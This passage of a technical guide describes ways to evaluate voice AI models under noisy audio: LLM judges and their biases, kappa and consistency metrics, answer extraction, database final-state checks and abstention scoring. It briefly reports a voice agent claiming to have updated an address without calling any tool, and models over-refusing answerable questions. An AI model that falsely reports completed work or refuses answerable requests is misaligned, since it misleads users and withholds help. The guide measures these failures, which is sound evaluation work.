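- a description of what a response must contain to earn each grade or meet each requirement
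- rules for empty responses, refusals and requests to repeat the question
- an order to quote the deciding words first and then give the verdict in a fixed format

The judge's instructions shouldn't name the model or mention the noise, because either might make the judge more lenient. Each criterion also needs its own score. In the chat-audio attacks test, a rule that let one low score pull down all the others made several results hard to interpret. A worked example can also help. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues included one and had the judge briefly justify its choice before answering.

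### Length, position and the judge's own style

LLM judges tend to prefer longer responses. Requirement lists can also favor them, because a response that mentions every possibility is more likely to include the required one. To counter this, Gosai and colleagues added requirements that certain content be absent, such as "Avoids mentioning leather products". Models with longer responses still met more requirements. Gosai and colleagues read a sample of responses from the Gemini models, which scored highest, and found no evidence that verbosity was the main reason, so better models may just write more. An evaluator can test a judge for length bias by adding two sentences that add no information to some responses and checking that their grades don't rise.

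In pairwise comparisons, a judge may favour whichever response comes first. To correct for this, evaluators can run every pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the judge's choice changes. The share of such ties is worth reporting, because a high share means the judge often can't tell the responses apart.

Judges may also favour text in their own style. Scale AI's Audio MultiChallenge doesn't allow any model under evaluation to act as a judge, but it does allow a judge from the same developer as a tested model. The chosen judge, o4-mini, and one of the tested models, GPT-4o Audio Preview, both come from OpenAI. Adding a judge from another developer can reduce the bias further. For the benchmark *C3*, Ma and colleagues averaged the verdicts of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Averaging only halves a bias that one of the two judges has, so it's better to look at each judge's verdicts separately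 as well. When a test compares a model's responses to noisy audio with its own responses to clean audio, much of this bias cancels out because the style is the same.

### How closely judges agree with people

Raw agreement can make a poor judge look good. If 90% of responses are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

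$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall pass rates but assigned verdicts at random. Suppose people and the judge each pass 90% of responses and agree on 91%. Chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so kappa is $(0.91-0.82)/0.18 = 0.50$. If each passed half of the responses, the same 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82. Noise changes the pass rate, so an evaluator should report both raw agreement and kappa for each condition.

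To validate their judge, Gosai and colleagues had people grade responses from GPT-4o Audio Preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro against all 1,712 requirements in the benchmark. Six language models then graded the same responses. Their agreement with the human grades, measured by kappa, was 0.873 for o4-mini, 0.870 for GPT-5 Mini, 0.811 for GPT-4.1, 0.808 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.787 for Mistral Medium and 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1. The difference between o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini is too small to matter.

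Gosai and colleagues put the judge's agreement with people at 93%, and conversations have 3.8 requirements on average. This agreement is strong, but small error rates add up when a response must meet every requirement. If errors were independent, the judge would make at least one wrong decision on about 24% of responses. Not all of these errors would change the overall verdict, since a response that fails two requirements still fails if the judge misses one of the failures.

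Agreement can also depend on the task and language. *SEA-SPEECHBENCH* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with native speakers on 100 responses per task and language. In one task the judge decided whether a model had named the right emotion, and in the other it graded, from 0 to 5, answers about spoken passages. The emotion columns show the Matthews correlation coefficient, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The answer columns show Spearman correlations.

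| Judge | Emotion, English prompts | Emotion, Southeast Asian prompts | Answers, English prompts | Answers, Southeast Asian prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The three judges look interchangeable on answers to English prompts, but on answers to prompts in Southeast Asian languages, Qwen3-Omni's correlation is less than half that of GPT-4.1. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge the answers and the cheaper Gemma model to judge emotions. The Southeast Asian figures are averages, so agreement in a single language could be lower.

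*MultiTalk* (2026) tested judges on a less clear-cut task, in which a speech model plays a named participant in a recorded conversation between several people. The judges scored the model's contributions on criteria such as relevance and keeping track of who said what. People scored 100 samples, 20 from each of five models. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, the final scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.898 and a Kendall correlation of 0.787 with the human scores. With Qwen3.5-27B, the correlations were 0.846 and 0.700. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties, 0.787 means the judge and the people ordered about 89% of pairs the same way.

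A judge can correlate well with human ratings on a mixed sample and still miss damage from noise. The five models differed widely in quality, so a judge could achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing good models from bad ones. A robustness test needs a judge that can distinguish a model's good responses from its slightly worse ones.

### When the judge needs the audio

For most noise tests, the judge doesn't need the user's audio, because a correct transcript is enough to decide whether an answer such as "the Amazon" is right. If the judge is given the noisy recording, it may mishear the same word as the model and approve an answer to the wrong question.

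Audio matters when the right response depends on the user's tone or when the test covers how the model's voice sounds. Ma and colleagues used LLM judges on transcripts for most of their tasks, but three experts listened to the responses in a task where models had to produce the right pauses and intonation. If only the user's tone matters, the evaluator can often describe it to the judge in writing ("the user sounded angry").

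Having the judge listen instead is riskier, as *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) found when it tested audio models as judges. The researchers synthesised each of 189 sentences with emotionally neutral wording in two contrasting emotions, such as anger and sadness, and wrote a suitable response to each version. The judge heard one version and chose between the two responses. Because the words were identical, a judge that ignored the tone could do no better than chance. In an easier test, the judge heard both versions and matched them with the responses.

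Miller and colleagues also built longer conversations in which the user became frustrated at different points, so the right response depended on when the tone changed. The table gives accuracy when the judge was prompted to pay attention to tone. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Judge | Single sentence, one version | Single sentence, both versions | Conversation, one version | Conversation, both versions |
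|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 65.3% | 91.0% | 51.6% | 66.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 58.7% | 83.1% | 53.0% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 55.9% | 49.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni-7B | 47.1% | 54.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro could usually distinguish the two versions when given audio of both, but in ordinary grading a judge gets only one. With only one version, Gemini-3-Pro was right less than two-thirds of the time. Without the prompt about tone, it scored 55.2%.

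To find the cause, Miller and colleagues asked the judges to name the emotion and, separately, to choose a response after reading a description of it. Gemini-3-Pro still failed the original task in 26% of the cases where it had passed both tests, so it often had the necessary skills but didn't combine them. GPT-4o more often failed to recognise the emotion.

The single-sentence test may be partly unfair. The five people who took it scored between 62% and 100%, so some of the synthetic emotions may have been unclear. On the conversations, people scored between 88% and 92%, which makes the judges' near-chance results there more convincing. Repeating the single-sentence test with recordings of human speakers produced a very similar pattern of failures.

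Newer models may do better, and evaluators can run the same kind of test on any audio judge before using it. They should count the pairs in which the judge gets both versions right, because a judge that always picks the same response gets half of the individual items right but none of the pairs.

### Human listeners

People can judge tone, clarity and content together. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Showdown*, collect votes from people using voice models for their own purposes on Scale's chat platform. On a small share of requests, the user gets answers from two models without knowing which is which, listens to at least three seconds of each, and votes for one or declares a tie. The user then gives one or more of three reasons for the loss:

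- the model misheard the request
- the content of the response was insufficient
- the voice sounded worse

These reasons distinguish failures that a single preference score would combine. Mishearing accounted for 51% of the complaints about GPT Realtime 1.5, while Qwen 3 Omni lost almost entirely because of its voice. Early in a conversation, most losses came from mishearing, but after ten turns they shifted towards content.

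The votes produce a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model 1 beats model 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1-\beta_2)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the estimated strength of each model. To keep the comparison fair, both answers start at the same time and use voices of the same gender. The answer that plays first still has a slight advantage, and users prefer longer answers, so human votes need some of the same corrections as LLM verdicts.

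*Voice Showdown* doesn't measure robustness, because it has no clean version of a noisy request. Users also can't always tell why an answer was bad, since an irrelevant reply could come from mishearing or poor reasoning. But the method is easy to adapt. Listeners can read the request, hear the responses to its clean and perturbed versions in random order, choose the better one and give a reason. The evaluator should report each reason per 100 comparisons rather than as a percentage of losses, because complaints about mishearing could double under noise while their share of all complaints stayed the same.

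### Validating a judge on perturbed responses

A judge that works well on clean responses may miss the errors that noise causes, especially fluent answers to a misheard question. Suppose a share $p$ of responses is acceptable, and the judge wrongly passes a share $a$ of the bad ones and wrongly fails a share $b$ of the good ones. Then

$$\text{judged pass rate} = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)$$

A judge with good overall agreement can still understate the damage from noise by more than a third. Suppose noise lowers the true pass rate from 90% to 60%, and the judge fails 5% of good responses in both conditions. If it passes 10% of bad responses on clean audio but 25% under noise, the judged pass rate falls from 86.5% to 67%. The measured drop is 19.5 points instead of 30, although the judge scores about 91% of all responses correctly.

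The following procedure checks for this.

1. **Sample each condition separately.** Take responses to the same requests under clean audio, mild noise and heavy noise. With 200 responses per condition, an agreement rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points. Clean audio may produce only 20 bad responses in 200, too few for a reliable estimate of how many the judge wrongly passes, so add more suspected failures and correct for their higher share when computing overall rates.
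2. **Have people grade the sample blind.** Two people grade each response without knowing the model or the condition. They use the judge's instruction and the correct transcript, and a third person settles disagreements. Kappa between the first two shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from the judge. If the test covers the voice itself, the graders also listen to the response.
3. **Run the judge at its final settings, at least twice.** Verdicts that change between runs put a limit on the judge's reliability.
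4. **Compare the errors by condition.** Calculate the shares of bad responses passed and good responses failed separately for clean, mild and heavy noise. Then compare the drop in the judge's pass rate with the drop in the human one, since that is the number the test will report.
5. **Plant known errors.** Add responses with a reversed "not", a changed number, an answer to a similar-sounding question, padding, or a sensible request to repeat. Planted errors show which kinds of mistake the judge misses, even if they are rare in the sample.
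6. **Revise on one set and confirm on another.** If the judge passes too many bad responses under noise, change the instruction or switch to a requirement list, and test it again on requests it hasn't graded before. If one condition remains unreliable, have people grade that condition. Repeat the check whenever the judge model, the language or the type of perturbation changes.

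## Checking answers, consistency and completed tasks

Behavioural checks apply to responses that either succeed or fail and so don't need a graded score. For example, they can record whether a model correctly answers seven times eight, or whether an airline's voice agent cancels a flight when a caller asks. A paraphrase of a correct answer isn't penalised, but a single wrong digit counts as a failure. The evaluator has to extract the outcome from a free response, then compare outcomes across audio conditions without letting averages hide changes in individual outcomes.

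### Extracting the answer

Simple rules for finding an answer in a response can easily give wrong results. The table shows two of them applied to responses to "What is seven times eight?", after software has converted number words to digits.

| Response | Contains 56 | Last number is 56 | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty-six. | Pass | Pass | Right |
| It's 56, because 7 times 7 is 49, plus 7. | Pass | Fail | Right |
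| It's 54, not 56. | Pass | Pass | Wrong |
| Either 54 or 56. | Pass | Pass | No single answer |
| Sorry, could you repeat that? | Fail | Fail | Asked again |

Noise may make a model hedge or explain more, and an answer-extraction rule that works on responses to clean audio then fails more often on responses to noisy audio. The extra failures look like an effect of noise on the model. It helps to record all the outcomes in the last column, not only right and wrong, and to read about 50 extracted answers from each condition.

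A fixed answer format avoids most of these problems. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) told models to output only the word "Answer" and a letter in double brackets. They extracted the letter by pattern matching and marked anything else as a parsing failure. When they changed the order of the options, they mapped each letter back to the option it stood for. This format suits a benchmark, but it's less suitable for testing a finished product because it changes the prompt.

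Letters are awkward as spoken answers because "B" and "D" sound alike and "A" is also a word, so asking for the text of the option is safer. *VoxEval* (Cui, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) kept the letters. It turned a general-knowledge test into speech, transcribed the models' spoken answers with Whisper and searched the transcripts for the chosen option. Random guessing would score 25%, but four of the five open models scored lower, and SpeechGPT scored almost zero.

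When Cui and colleagues shifted the pitch of the questions, Moshi's accuracy fell from 12.2% to 6.1%. Scores that far below chance usually mean that the model often didn't name a valid option, so the drop doesn't show whether Moshi misunderstood more questions or just named an option less often. The result is clearer for GLM-4-Voice, the one model above chance, which fell from 37.6% to 33.5%. A cascade of Whisper and Llama 3.1 fell from 55.3% to 45.7%. Background noise changed the scores of GLM-4-Voice and the cascade by less than one percentage point each.

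Whisper may also have lowered some scores by mistranscribing spoken answers. In a small check, it got 3 of 300 words wrong for GLM-4-Voice and 12 of 78 for Moshi. For the mathematics questions, Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4o extract the answers, and accuracy stayed within 4 points of the string-matching result.

Names need a list of accepted forms, because a recogniser may misspell a correct answer. Allowing a fixed number of wrong letters is risky, since a limit of two that accepts "Oronoko" for "Orinoco" would also accept "Austria" for "Australia". A better rule is to accept a misspelling only if it is closer to the correct answer than to any other plausible answer.

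### Accuracy under layered noise

*RSA-Bench* combines several kinds of extraction and scoring in one noise test. Zhang and colleagues drew the noise recordings from four sound scenes:

- Pasture: cows, dogs, hens and sheep
- Extreme weather: rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes
- Classroom: a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking
- Outdoors: children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass

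The table shows the largest loss on each of the six tasks among the models tested with four outdoor sounds. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored four of the tasks from 0 to 5, and the paper converts those scores to percentages.

| Task | Scoring | Model with the largest loss | Clean | Four outdoor sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Word error rate | Qwen3-Omni | 1.7% | 557.2% |
| Speaker's gender | LLM judge | SALMONN | 82.4 | 59.7 |
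| Speaker's emotion | LLM judge | Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 53.0 | 10.6 |
| Spoken arithmetic | Exact number | GPT-4o-Audio | 93% | 3% |
| Questions about a passage | LLM judge | SeaLLMs-Audio | 78.6 | 55.7 |
| Spoken instructions | LLM judge | GPT-4o-Audio | 78.2 | 6.4 |

The fall in arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 3% is easy to interpret because a program checked the answers by comparing numbers. All the arithmetic scores are whole percentages, which suggests a set of only 100 problems, but sampling error could not plausibly explain a 90-point loss. The word error rate of 557% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues found that models under heavy noise sometimes repeated one word endlessly or talked about the audio instead of transcribing it. Evaluators should count these failures separately from mishearing.

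With three sounds in the mix, Qwen3-Omni got 72% of the arithmetic right in the classroom, 44% in the pasture, 29% in extreme weather and 18% outdoors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low outdoor score to sounds that resemble speech, such as children's voices. That's plausible, but it's unclear how the noise was scaled, so some of the difference may be due to volume.

Four standard noise-removal programs, applied before the audio reached the model, usually made results worse. With one classroom sound, Qwen2-Audio's word error rate rose from 4.2% without noise removal to between 5.6% and 12.9% with it. Accuracy on arithmetic fell from 62% to between 29% and 55%. A few scores improved slightly. For example, DeepFilterNet, a neural noise remover, raised the score on questions about passages from 78.7 to 81.3.

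Noise removal can delete quiet consonants along with the noise, and it can leave artefacts that were rare in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, but they don't report results for noise removal on clean recordings. If the score fell there too, the programs must be damaging the speech. The classroom was also the mildest scene, so there was less noise to remove and less to gain from removing it.

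### Accuracy, flips and correctness in every condition

Each result so far is an average for a single condition, so it doesn't show whether the same questions failed in every condition. Suppose an evaluator asks the same 100 questions in five audio conditions and the model gets 80% right in each. The share of questions it gets right in all five can be anything from 0% to 80%.

| Where the errors fall | Right in all five conditions | Changes between right and wrong, from one condition to another |
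|---|---|---|
| The same 20 questions fail every time | 80% | 0% |
| Errors are independent of each other | about 33% | about 32% |
| A different 20 questions fail in each condition | 0% | 40% |

In the last case, each condition produces 20 errors, and five times 20 covers all 100 questions exactly once. In general, if $a_j$ is the accuracy in condition $j$ and $C$ is the share of questions answered correctly in every condition, then

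$$\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_j (1-a_j)\Big) \;\le\; C \;\le\; \min_j a_j$$

With accuracies of 95% in all five conditions, $C$ would have to lie between 75% and 95%.

When average accuracy is compared between two conditions, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out, as they did when Li, Lin and Lee added silence. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't affect the average.

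López and colleagues define two rates that keep this information. Suppose there are $n$ questions and $m$ versions of each, $r_{ij}$ is the response to version $j$ of question $i$, and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if that response is correct and 0 if not. The correctness rate is the share of questions answered correctly in every version:

$$\mathrm{CoR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{m} c_{ij}$$

The consistency rate is the average share of pairs of versions that get the same answer, whether it's right or wrong:

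$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{number of pairs } j<k \text{ with } r_{ij}=r_{ik}}{m(m-1)/2}$$

If a model answers B in four conditions and C in the fifth, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so that question contributes 0.6 to the average.

López and colleagues kept the audio fixed and changed only the text, by reordering the options or rewording the questions and options. Their results therefore don't measure the effect of noise, but the same formulas work if the versions are audio conditions. On the speech benchmark MMSU, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy varied only between 60.2% and 61.4% across 24 orders of the options, but its correctness rate, the share of questions it got right in all 24, was only 42%. Using the correctness rate instead of average accuracy can also reverse a ranking. On MMAU, Kimi-Audio had a higher average accuracy than Audio Flamingo 2 (63.8% against 58.9%)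 but a lower correctness rate (33% against 43%).

The correctness rate can only stay the same or fall as the evaluator adds versions. If each response had an independent 95% chance of being right, the model would get every version of a question right 70% of the time with 7 versions and 29% with 24. Two correctness rates are comparable only if they cover the same number of versions. The rate also needs a repeat baseline, computed from the same number of clean runs.

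### What a small change in accuracy can hide

*AnchorPrompt* tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the audio benchmark MMAR before applying its own method. Moving every answer option to a new position lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, but the model kept the same answer on only 69.5% of the questions. In the test set of 637 questions, about 194 answers changed, with a net loss of about 15 correct answers.

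We can't tell from those two figures how many answers went from right to wrong. The model got 54.2% right with the original order. If every changed response involved a correct answer, 16.4% of the questions went from right to wrong and 14.1% from wrong to right. At the other extreme, only 2.3% went from right to wrong, and the other changes were between wrong answers or between a wrong answer and a refusal. So the model could have got anywhere from about 38% to 52% of the questions right both times.

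The next table compares the reordering with audio changes on the same model and benchmark. The noise and masking rows each combine two levels.

| Change | Accuracy, in points | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|
| Options reordered | −2.3 | 69.5% |
| White noise at 10 and 0 dB | −8.0 | 76.3% |
| Echo lasting one second | −7.4 | 67.7% |
| 40% and 60% of the recording silenced | −14.3 | 64.8% |

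Noise lowered accuracy over three times as much as reordering the answer options did, but it changed fewer answers. A plausible explanation is that reordering turns some uncertain answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while noise mostly removes information the model needs. When *AnchorPrompt* reordered the options for Audio Flamingo 3 on MMAR, a third of the answers changed, but accuracy rose by 0.5 points. The models decoded greedily, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for few of these changes.

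High consistency isn't necessarily good, because a model that refuses every question is perfectly consistent. *AnchorPrompt* gave Qwen2.5-Omni a written instruction to answer only when the recording supported an option. On MMAR with noise, the model's consistency rose from 76.3% to 77.5%, but its accuracy fell from 46.2% to 35.6%. It refused more often, even on clean audio, where its refusal rate rose from 14.4% to 33.4%. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy and refusal rate alongside consistency.

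### Entropy and Fleiss' kappa

The consistency rate counts agreeing pairs. Wei and colleagues measure how much answers vary in two other ways. They used synthetic voices to read 400 multiple-choice questions and their options aloud in English, Chinese and Korean. Each question had up to 28 spoken versions, with different accents, male and female voices, and two orders of the options.

Answer entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the four options. If $p(o)$ is the share of versions in which the model chose option $o$, then

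$$H = -\sum_{o\in\{A,B,C,D\}} p(o)\,\log_4 p(o)$$

where an option that the model never chose contributes 0. The logarithm has base 4 so that $H$ runs from 0, when all the answers are the same, to 1, when they are spread evenly over the four options. With B in four of five versions and C in the fifth, $H = -(0.8\log_4 0.8 + 0.2\log_4 0.2) = 0.36$. With three Bs and two Cs it is 0.49. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of 0.

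To find out which alteration causes the variation, Wei and colleagues compare entropy between conditions, such as the male and female voices. The difference in entropy can fail to show a complete change of answer. If a model always answers B to the male voice and C to the female voice, the entropy is 0 for both, so the difference is also 0.

Fleiss' kappa does detect such a flip. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects agreement for chance, but it allows more than two raters. Here the "raters" are the levels of one alteration. In the invented example below, four voices ask the same question at three noise levels, and the last column gives the share of pairs in each row that agree.

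| Voice | Clean | Mild noise | Heavy noise | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | 1 |
| 2 | B | B | B | 1 |
| 3 | B | B | C | 1/3 |
| 4 | C | C | C | 1 |

The average agreement $\bar{P}$ is 0.833. Of the 12 answers, 8 are B and 4 are C, so two answers drawn at random would match with probability $P_e = (8/12)^2 + (4/12)^2 = 0.556$. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P}-P_e}{1-P_e} = \frac{0.833-0.556}{1-0.556} = 0.625$$

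Computing kappa for one question, as Wei and colleagues do, can give odd results. Suppose the model answers B to voice 4 at all three noise levels. It now gives the same answer in 11 of 12 cases and is steadier overall, but chance agreement rises to 0.847 and kappa drops to −0.09. If all 12 answers were B, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. In a noise test, computing one kappa over the whole question set, with each question as a row, makes more sense. Correct answers then differ between rows, so chance agreement stays low.

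Wei and colleagues found kappas of roughly 0.4 to 0.8 when the accent or gender changed, and usually negative kappas when the options were reversed. The kappas for accent and gender may be high partly because the option order changed the answers between rows, as voice 4 did in the example. Reversing the options also lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by between 0.5 and 6.75 points in every combination of language, accent and gender.

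In a further test in English, Wei and colleagues changed the speed and loudness of cloned voices. For all the models tested, playing the speech at 0.75 or 1.25 times normal speed shifted the entropy more than playing it at 0.5 or 1.5 times normal loudness. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n E4B transcribe each question before answering it. With this cascade, the answers varied less with accent, gender and language than when the models answered the audio directly. This is some evidence that irrelevant features of a voice affect a cascade less, but it does not show that the answers are more accurate.

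### Tool calls and the final state

Many voice agents act on a request by calling software tools, and these calls are easier to check than speech. If a user asks for a 15-minute timer, the right call might be `set_timer(minutes=15)`. The evaluator checks that the agent called the right tool with the right values and made no extra calls. It needs to normalise the values, since 900 seconds is also correct. If noise causes the agent to turn "fifteen" into `minutes=50`, it fails the check, even if it confirms that it has set the timer.

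Longer tasks often allow several correct sequences of calls. An agent can look up an order by its number or by the customer's email address, so comparing its calls with a single reference solution would reject some correct ones. Evaluators therefore usually run the agent on a test database and compare the final contents with the correct ones. This also exposes false claims of success. A text comparison could give full marks to an agent described in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which said "I've updated your shipping address" without calling any tool.

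*τ-Voice* has 278 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. A language model plays the customer, and a speech synthesiser turns its text into speech. *Jarvis* (2026), which tests its own voice agent on the same tasks, explains that a task counts as solved only if the final database and the required actions are both correct. When the agent also has to tell the customer something, *τ-Voice* uses a language model to check what it said, because spoken wording varies too much for string matching.

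The voice systems date from December 2025 to February 2026. When the tasks were given as text, the language model GPT-5 completed 85% of them. The older GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, completed 54%. The voice results were as follows.

| Voice system | Clean | Realistic | Share of clean score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | 31% | 26% | 17% |
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% | 28% |
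| xAI, Grok voice agent | 51% | 38% | 24% |

The gap between 85% and 51% can't be attributed to speech alone, because GPT-5 is a different model from any of the voice systems and has time to reason before it answers. With clean audio, the best voice system scored only 3 points below GPT-4.1. Isolating the effect of speech would require testing the same model on the same tasks in both speech and text.

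The drop from clean to realistic calls is a fairer comparison, but it reflects more than noise. Both kinds of call went through telephone compression. The realistic ones added background noise, dropped audio and muffling, as well as different accents, interruptions, coughs and remarks to other people. Ray and colleagues tested these groups of changes separately on the 114 retail tasks. Averaged over the three systems, accuracy fell by 4 points with noise and other damage to the audio, 7 points with interruptions and similar behaviour, and 10 points with accents. With accents, accuracy fell most for xAI's system, by 18 points, and by only 1 point for Google's. Ray and colleagues treat the accent result as indicative because the voices were synthetic. Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, such as the 4 points that xAI's system gained when customers interrupted it.

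Checking the final state doesn't show why a task failed, so two people reviewed 91 failed calls. In 48 of these, the task had succeeded for most systems on clean audio and failed for most under realistic conditions. The reviewers blamed 16 of the 48 on mishearing and 16 on faulty reasoning by the agent. Names and email addresses were a common obstacle, because an agent that mishears them can't verify the customer or go any further. The number of reasoning errors is harder to interpret, because agents vary between runs and some of these tasks may have failed under realistic conditions by chance.

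Repeated attempts help with that problem. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later benchmark of voice agents, also checks the final state and reports pass^k, the probability that an agent completes a task in all $k$ attempts. This is similar to a correctness rate, but it covers repeated runs instead of altered versions. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt would complete a task three times in a row about 22% of the time. On a single attempt, no tested system completed more than 67.4% of the tasks in any of the benchmark's six simulated settings.

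### What behavioural checks miss

Checking only the extracted answer ignores the rest of the response. If the question is whether to take a tablet with food, "Yes, and take a double dose if you forget one" passes a check for "yes". A curt reply and a patient explanation also get the same score if they contain the same answer. Where the rest of the response matters, the evaluator also needs a judge or a requirement list.

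A completed task can also be unpleasant for the user. In *τ-Voice*, xAI's system completed the most tasks under realistic conditions but interrupted the customer about 84 times per 100 turns. Ray and colleagues measured such interruptions separately, but not tone, naturalness or satisfaction. Their simulated customer also read the agent's words as text, so a garbled voice could not have made a task fail. The reviewers found the agents' speech intelligible in all 91 failed calls, so using text probably made little difference here. The simulated customer is also more patient than a real one, who might have hung up.

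All-or-nothing scoring gives very different failures the same score. Suppose a customer asks an agent to exchange a puzzle, correct an address and cancel an order. An agent that completes only the first two tasks gets a zero, as does one that does nothing or one that cancels the wrong order. Recording how many requested and unrequested changes the agent made distinguishes these cases with almost no extra effort.

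Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions make noise look less harmful than it is. If a model can work out 80% of the answers on clean audio and guesses the rest from four options, its accuracy is 85%. If noise halves the share it can work out to 40%, its accuracy falls only to 55%, because it guesses a quarter of the other 60% correctly. Requiring a correct answer in all five conditions nearly eliminates the effect of luck, since five independent guesses are all correct only about once in 1,000 tries.

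A model can still answer consistently and correctly through a lucky habit, such as choosing the longest option. In data from López and colleagues, the longest option was correct for 45% of the items, and three of their four models chose it about half the time. A model with this habit can get the same question right in every condition without hearing it, so the run without audio matters here too. Checking the final state of a database can have the same problem. If the fare rules forbid a refund, the correct final state is an unchanged booking, and an agent that understood nothing the caller said will also leave the booking unchanged.

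## Testing cases in which the response should change

Suppose a burst of static covers the word "South" in "What is the longest river in South America?" A model that answers "The Amazon" gives the same response as it would to the clean audio, but it guessed the continent. "Did you say North or South America?" is a better response, but it would score lower on any measure of similarity to the clean response. The same problem arises when every word is audible but the speaker's tone reverses the meaning.

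### Abstention, repair and over-refusal

A recording is unanswerable if a careful listener couldn't work out the answer from it. The same behaviour can be right or wrong depending on whether the recording is answerable.

| What the model does | Answerable recording | Unanswerable recording |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | Right or wrong | Hallucinated answer |
| Declines to answer | Over-refusal | Abstention |
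| Asks the user to repeat or clarify | Needless request, usually counted as over-refusal | Repair |

A lucky guess still counts as a hallucinated answer, because the model had no basis for it.

The hallucination rate is the share of unanswerable items that the model answers anyway. The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable items that it declines. A model can get a hallucination rate of 0% by refusing everything, or an over-refusal rate of 0% by answering everything, so neither rate is informative alone. In *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash frequently refused questions that the recording did answer. It averaged only 16.6% accuracy on the speech tasks, which on its own would suggest that the model can't hear well.

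### Covering the answer with noise

In *Pardon?*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made answerable and unanswerable versions of the same recordings. Each recording comes with a written question about it and a known answer. They covered one randomly chosen function word, such as an article or a preposition, in the answerable version and the answer itself in the unanswerable version.

In one recording, a speaker mentions liking Miami and a second speaker names Boston as a favourite city. The models must name the second speaker's favourite. When "Boston" was covered, Audio Flamingo 3 answered Miami, DeSTA2.5-Audio answered Michigan, GPT-4o answered Paris and Gemini 2.5 answered London. All four answered correctly when a function word was covered instead.

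Huang and colleagues measure competence, $C$, as the average accuracy on the original and answerable versions. For the unanswerable version, an LLM judge gives 1 point for a response that identifies the missing information, 0.5 for a generic refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The average is the repair score, $R$. They combine the two in the Evaluability Awareness and Repair score, which is their harmonic mean:

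$$\mathrm{EAR} = \frac{2CR}{C+R}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so high accuracy can't make up for constant guessing. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the seven models, on short conversations and on longer recordings.

| Model | Short: $C$ | Short: $R$ | Short: EAR | Long: $C$ | Long: $R$ | Long: EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 5.5 | 37.7 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
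| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 53.5 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 40.6 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 70.8 | 14.2 | 23.7 | 39.5 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 65.7 | 11.2 | 19.1 |

Most of these models answered well when they had the information they needed, but guessed when it was missing. Huang and colleagues also conclude that missing information is harder to notice in long recordings. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 and Qwen2-Audio, but the other four models in the table have higher repair scores on long recordings than on short ones.

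The judge's instructions give full marks to a refusal that blames missing audio, even if the model asks for nothing, so Gemini's repair score of 63.0 doesn't mean that it asked for a repetition 63% of the time. A score of 37.7 could come from 37.7% explicit repairs or from 75.4% generic refusals. Because $C$ counts a needless refusal as a wrong answer, we can't tell whether Qwen2-Audio's 5.5 reflects over-refusal or mishearing. Reporting the share of each behaviour would solve all three problems.

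Widening the gap around the covered answer raised the combined score for most models, so they seem to detect a missing phrase more easily than a missing word. Telling the models to transcribe the recording first had little consistent effect.

### Silence and extreme noise

*AnchorPrompt* tested refusals under two extreme perturbations, silencing the whole recording and adding white noise at −20 dB. The multiple-choice questions and their options were given in writing. The table shows results on the audio benchmark MMAU for the unmodified models, the same models with a written instruction to decline when the evidence is insufficient, and models with the paper's own method. That method inserts eight trained vectors between the audio and the question and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

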